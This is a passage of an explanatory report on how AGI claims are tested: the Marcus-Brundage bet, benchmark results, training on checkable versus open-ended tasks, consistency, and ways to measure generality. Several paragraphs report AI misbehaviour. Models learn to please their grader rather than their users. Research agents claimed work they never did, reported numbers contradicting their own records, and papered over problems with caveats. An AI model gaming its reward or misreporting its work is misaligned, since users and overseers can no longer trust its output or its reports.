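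**Biographies and obituaries.** Marcus and Brundage later specified that these must match the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. Live Science reports that in OpenAI's own tests Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. The Next Web quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that OpenAI published "barely any details about the evaluation". The details matter here. If 4.2% is the share of answers that contain an invention, about 96% of obituaries would be free of them. If it is the share of individual claims that are invented, and an obituary makes 40 independent claims, the figure would be only

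$$0.958^{40} \approx 18\%$$

The bet excludes only "obvious" inventions, and a developer could have the system check each claim against its sources, so the system may already be able to do this task.

**Books and screenplays.** Readers preferred a fine-tuned model's literary passages to those of trained writers, but the passages were about a page long. A prizewinning book has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages, and a screenplay has to work when actors perform it. The bet also requires the system to write both with little or no human involvement.

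**Discoveries.** AI's results in mathematics are the main reason to take this task seriously. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, it is surely important enough. But the task allows little or no human involvement, and Alpöge chose the approach. OpenAI's unreleased models may come closer to meeting that condition, although running thousands of agents could exceed the bet's budget. Judges would also have to decide whether a proof that hardly anyone understands has shifted a paradigm or only settled a question.

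**Translating proofs.** After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage clarified that a system should translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need a limited amount of extra reading. Nobody seems to have run exactly this trial, but agents have already translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Those were much harder than translating a typical paper, so it would be pedantic not to count this test as passed.

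In OpenAI's announcement, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which develops AI for legal work, praised Astra for working like "a discerning lawyer". Harvey is a business partner of OpenAI, so his praise is much weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Software can easily check part of a legal brief by looking up every case it cites, but a lawyer has to judge whether the brief would persuade a court.

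AI agents have written millions of lines of Lean code that do exactly what they should, but the goal there is a precise statement that Lean can check. The bet's coding task starts with a description in ordinary language, perhaps from someone who can't program. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the November version of Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The bet also requires the code to be bug-free, which few human programmers could reliably achieve at that length.

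**Video games.** Playing video games has little to do with language, theorems or paid work, and comes closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence of this ability. OpenAI adds that Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But *Slay the Spire* and the ARC games let players think for as long as they like between moves. "Almost any" game would include fast three-dimensional ones, in which players must decide quickly.

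On this reading, AI has met one task, has arguably met five, and has not been shown to meet the other four. Even if the judges accepted all five arguable tasks, the total would be six, two short of the eight required. Astra's own case is weaker, because the best evidence on proofs and discoveries comes from other systems.

Three of the four tasks that AI has not been shown to do are language-centred, and the fourth, writing legal briefs, also depends heavily on persuasive prose. This only hints that language is the harder area for AI. Half of the ten tasks are language-centred, so four tasks picked at random would include at least three of these about 26% of the time. Ease of marking also differs between the tasks. AI has clearly met only one, which is also the only one a computer can mark. The language tasks are the hardest to mark, and some may be unproven mainly because nobody has organised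 enough readers or viewers to judge them.

### A standard that hardly anyone could meet

Marcus and Brundage say that an ordinary adult might manage four of their tasks, that two require human experts, and that four push the limits of the most proficient people. A reader commenting on the bet objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

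The pass mark of eight makes this objection hard to answer. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six, and would still need two of the four hardest tasks: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries and translating proofs. If the proof task is already met, the system would still need one of the other three. Hardly anyone has done any of those three, and someone who had would probably fail most of the expert tasks in other fields. The tasks therefore make sense as sufficient evidence of generality, but a score below eight doesn't show that a system is less general than a person.

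Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* goes further and accuses critics of moving the goalposts from AGI to superintelligence. Forrester, a research firm, had set out its own criteria in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It judges that Astra now only just meets them. Unlike Brockman and Huang, Forrester committed to criteria in advance, but they are undemanding. Its first stage of AGI needs close supervision and works within a specific domain. Forrester also admits that what Astra learned in the ARC games "dies with the run", whereas most people would expect an AGI to retain what it learns.

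Marcus's position rests on more than the ten tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI would need something like them. He said the key unknown was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, but he was writing before agents finished translating the classification of finite simple groups in October.

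Three days later he replied more sharply to Huang. According to Forrester, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he also argued that Astra fell short of the usual definitions of AGI, because strong results in areas such as programming don't show that a system has the full range of abilities. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus from earlier in the year, had made a similar distinction between high benchmark scores and flexibility in the real world.

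Marcus's complaint about definitions is the strongest part of his case, and it would hold even if an AI system completed all ten tasks. His list of tasks is a weaker reply to Huang, because Marcus also helped develop the AGI Score, whose standard is a well-educated adult. Astra's full AGI Score results, including whether it could remember a story two days later, would have addressed Huang's claim more directly than asking whether it could win an Oscar.

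## Where the tests agree and differ, and whether any can define AGI

Brockman and Huang pointed to a new model, and Marcus answered with a list of tasks that no model had done. Many arguments about AGI follow this pattern because each side has a different test in mind. The table shows the nine cases as of December 2026. Its columns on training and test conditions contain judgements, not measurements.

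| Case | What it measures | Who judges | Can training target it? | Effect of test conditions | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Seeming human in conversation | Human interrogators | Easily; even a persona prompt works | Large: persona, length, choice of judges | Passed in short trials |
| Humour | Making people laugh | Readers and audiences, who often disagree | Partly | Large: audience, human selection of jokes | Near amateur level in 2025 |
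| Self-awareness | Accurate reports about oneself | Mostly automatic scoring | Partly; guessing rates can fall quickly | Large: wording, strength of injection | Present but unreliable |
| Creativity | Varied ideas, good prose | Formulas, AI judges or readers | Easily for word lists and literary style | Large: length, choice of readers | Ahead on short passages, unproven on books |
| Mathematics | Correct answers and proofs | A script or proof checker | Very easily | Moderate: computing budget, human guidance | Famous open problems solved |
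| Paid work | Work that a client would accept | Experts and evaluators | Partly | Large: tools, time, human or AI graders | 41.3% of freelance projects |
| Profit | Money earned, or the ability to earn it | Customers, then a board or panel | Indirectly | Very large: prices and competitors | Clause dropped without a ruling |
| AGI Score | Ten cognitive abilities | Mostly answer keys | Partly | Moderate: whether tools are allowed | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
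| GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | The game itself | Partly | Very large: 62.7% or 99.9% | Games saturated, AGI disputed |

Test conditions affect the results of every test. A persona prompt doubled one model's success in the Turing test, and a different harness added 37 points to Astra's score. Anyone who defined AGI as a benchmark score would also have to specify the conditions.

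The tests also compare machines with different people. The Turing test used students or paid participants, GDPval used professionals with about 14 years' experience, and ARC-AGI-3 used the median player among those who finished a level. The Riemann hypothesis had no human comparison because no person had proved it. "Human level" means something different from test to test, so counting the passes doesn't show how close AI is to AGI.

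### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Developers can reward a model for any answer that a program can check, just as they can for proofs that Lean accepts. The model attempts a problem several times, the program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about this kind of training, describes it as checking the answer but not the steps used to reach it.

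*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five conditions that make a task easy to train for: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. Most formal proofs meet the first four conditions, but a joke meets none of those four, because people disagree about whether it is funny, each reader needs time to read it, and some laugh out of politeness.

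Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. His evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to check. But benchmark makers choose checkable tasks for convenience, so there are few uncheckable ones for comparison. Easy checking also can't help a model that never succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that successes may be rare in training that rewards correct answers. If a model solves a problem in only 0.01% of attempts, 64 attempts have a 0.6% chance of including a success, so training rarely has one to reward.

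No program can mark a joke or an essay in this way, so developers reward the model indirectly. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. The method depends on how well the reward model has learned people's taste, and it can learn little when people barely agree on which joke is funnier. The model being trained can also learn to produce what its grader likes instead of what its users like. Mowshowitz suspects this of the November version of Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

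Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two signals by training copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, with a reward model scoring its answers. The chat benchmarks in the table measure how often the model's answers beat another model's.

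| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics with a checker | After chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics practice improved the model's chat, but the gain was only 45% of that from chat practice when measured on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. This is some evidence that skill trained on checkable tasks partly carries over to other work. More surprisingly, chat practice helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. But an AI model judged the chat answers and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, and a model this small may not behave like the leading ones.

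### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is a trial that all three authors helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results.

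The agents seem to have lacked judgement more than technical skill. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. However, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

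*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger trial with a similar result. Scientists at American national laboratories each supplied an idea for a follow-up to a published paper and the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

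Xuan (2026), in *REE*, found almost the opposite. On 100 research problems from five areas of science, Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution 86% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 81% of the time. But each problem came with a working solution to improve and a score that measured the improvement, so an agent could try something, see whether the score rose, and try again. The winning solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods. AI can evidently do some kinds of research very well, and it does best when it can tell whether it is making progress.

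These trials support the claim that there is a gap, but showing that it is growing would take repeated measurements on both sides. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, the best score more than doubled between July and November, so performance on open-ended work is also improving quickly, at least when the client's brief is clear.

### Right once or right every time

A high score can also hide mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

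The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. With four attempts at each question family, they always got at least one answer right. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 scored 80 points lower when it had to be right consistently than when it had to be right only once.

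A simple case shows why the measures differ so much. Suppose that a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and that its mistakes are independent. In four tries, the chances of at least one right answer and of four right answers are

$$1 - 0.03^4 \approx 99.9999\% \qquad\qquad 0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

If a job had 20 such steps and nobody corrected any mistakes, the model would finish without an error only 54% of the time, which would matter far more to an employer than its 97% success rate on each step.

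Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped models much less than it did with text. The exam concentrates on weak spots, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once. The 85.8% therefore probably understates how consistent the best models are on easy questions in general. People also make careless mistakes, so a test for AGI should require an ordinary adult's consistency, not perfection.

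Definitions of AGI rarely say how consistent a system must be. OpenAI's charter requires systems to "outperform humans" but doesn't say whether a brilliant system that makes a strange mistake every few hours would qualify.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here, in an article titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

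They assume that people have general intelligence, by which they mean doing well in many areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work. They reject several requirements for AGI because people don't meet them either. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, a system needn't be perfect, master every subject, think the way people do or surpass them. They compare language models' fabrications to people's false memories, and argue that a system can be intelligent without a body because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

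Chen and colleagues propose to judge whether machines are intelligent as we judge other people, from many pieces of evidence rather than any single test. They sort the evidence into three levels. The first includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes Olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two, which is as much as one could ask of nearly any person.

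Comparing AI with individual people is fairer than expecting it to write prizewinning novels. But the three levels are based on what people find hard, and a machine can reach the second level while lacking abilities that people at the first level have. An Olympiad medallist can almost certainly remember what happened last week, whereas GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. We therefore need to test machines for basic abilities that we can safely assume people have.

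Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that success on benchmarks is not the same as flexibility in new situations. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. They also describe a study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the models stayed confident, while people tended to withhold judgement.

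The pigeons are a good reason not to generalise from one skill. But we know the birds' limits from what they fail to do elsewhere, so they don't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Tests can also measure flexibility in new situations, as ARC-AGI-3 does, though only in games. Some of the evidence has changed since early 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues thought that AI's successes with open mathematical problems mainly reflected fast searching and recombining of known techniques, which is harder to believe after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their doubts about reliability have held up better, given the results of *Humanity's First Exam* and the research papers that reported work nobody had done.

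### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Chen and colleagues object to sceptics who respond to every AI success by predicting failure just beyond what AI can currently do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments and that others have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work.

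The history doesn't fully support either complaint. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, so the economic meaning is as old as the term. People have also moved the standard in both directions, making it easier by dropping physical tasks when robotics fell behind and harder by asking for Nobel-quality discoveries.

Changing a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. Someone in 1960 might have believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well. Deep Blue showed that this was wrong, so that person should have stopped using chess as the test. The change is fair if the sceptic explains what the old test missed and names a result that would count next time. If no result would count, evidence can no longer test the sceptic's claim.

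It also helps to give the warning early, so that nobody can fairly call it an objection invented after models did well on the test. ARC Prize said before Astra existed that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) stated, while models were still doing badly on that exam, that a high score "would not alone suggest" AGI.

Some of the dispute is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* essay, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People can have general intelligence to different degrees, while "AGI" in OpenAI's charter is a threshold defined by performance on most economically valuable work. A system could have considerable general intelligence and still fall well short of that threshold.

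### How much one test should count

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a passed test should change someone's mind. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 300 are generally intelligent. Before any test, the chance that a randomly chosen system is general is 30%. Suppose that 90% of the general systems pass a certain test, but so do 60% of the others. That makes 270 general systems and 420 others, so the chance that a system which passes is general is

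$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{270}{690} \approx 39\%$$

Now suppose that only 10% of the other systems pass. The chance becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{270}{340} \approx 79\%$$

General systems do equally well on both tests, so the second is much better evidence only because other systems usually fail it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test that is hard for people can still be weak evidence about a machine. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a machine without general intelligence could pass.

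The first test is more useful when a system fails it. Only 30 general systems fail, compared with 280 others, so the chance that a failing system is general drops from 30% to about 10%. Basic tests of memory or common sense may likewise help rule out AGI but provide little evidence for it when a system passes.

The example also applies to Chen and colleagues' idea of accumulating evidence. If a system passes ten tests like the first one, and the results are independent within each group of systems, the chance that it is general rises to about 96%. But if every system that passes one of the tests passes them all, the other nine add nothing and the chance stays at 39%. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between, and models that do well on one written test usually do well on others. Ten more exams would therefore add less evidence than a single test of something quite different, such as managing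 a café for a year.

Once companies start training their systems for a test, a larger share of systems without general intelligence can pass it, perhaps 60% instead of 10%. The same score is then weaker evidence of general intelligence than before. A sceptic who says so is not moving the goalposts, provided there is evidence that companies trained for the test or that narrow systems have passed it.

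A benchmark could define AGI only if every general system passed it and no other system did, even after companies began training for it. None of the nine tests is close to meeting this standard. Adopting a persona can help a system pass a Turing test, a specialised theorem prover can produce proofs that pass a proof checker, and a lucky product can meet a profit target. The AGI Score is the best candidate because it covers the most abilities, but its total can hide a complete lack of lasting memory.

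### Fixing the rules first

Several proposals would make claims of AGI easier to judge without waiting for a perfect test. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about AI systems may never settle the argument over AGI, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people value different abilities. He suggests examining who wrote a definition, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rules. The original agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have done badly on two of these points, because OpenAI judged whether the definition had been met and stood to gain if it had.

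Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators should state how they infer an ability from a score. Suppose a question involves both arithmetic and careful reading. One evaluator might assume that a system needs both skills to answer it, and another that either skill could be enough, so they would draw different conclusions from the same wrong answer. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify such assumptions.

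Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. In their basic definition, a model's generality is its average performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ describes how likely each task is to come up. They compare two engineers who build robots to play sports. One prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and may find that it can't play polo. The other aims for good performance across all three sports, and doesn't need a theory of "athletic intelligence" to do so.

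An average can hide failures, so they add a second measure based on how widely a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. A narrower spread counts as more general. Used alone, this measure gives odd results. By their formula, a system that does every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder is only one-eighth as general as one that stops at difficulty 1, because its successes cover a wider range. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

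Somebody also has to choose $Q$. If it reflects what employers pay for, the result resembles OpenAI's definition, and if it gives equal weight to ten mental abilities, the result resembles the AGI Score. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal, and notes that researchers dispute what both "generality" and "intelligence" mean. With measured generality, they would still disagree, but about a published list of weights that people can inspect and change.

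If the exact tasks are published in advance, companies can train for them. An independent body could instead announce only the range of tasks, the human comparison group, the permitted tools and the required success rate. After a company submitted a finished model, the body would draw new tasks from that range and give them to the model and the human group under the same conditions.
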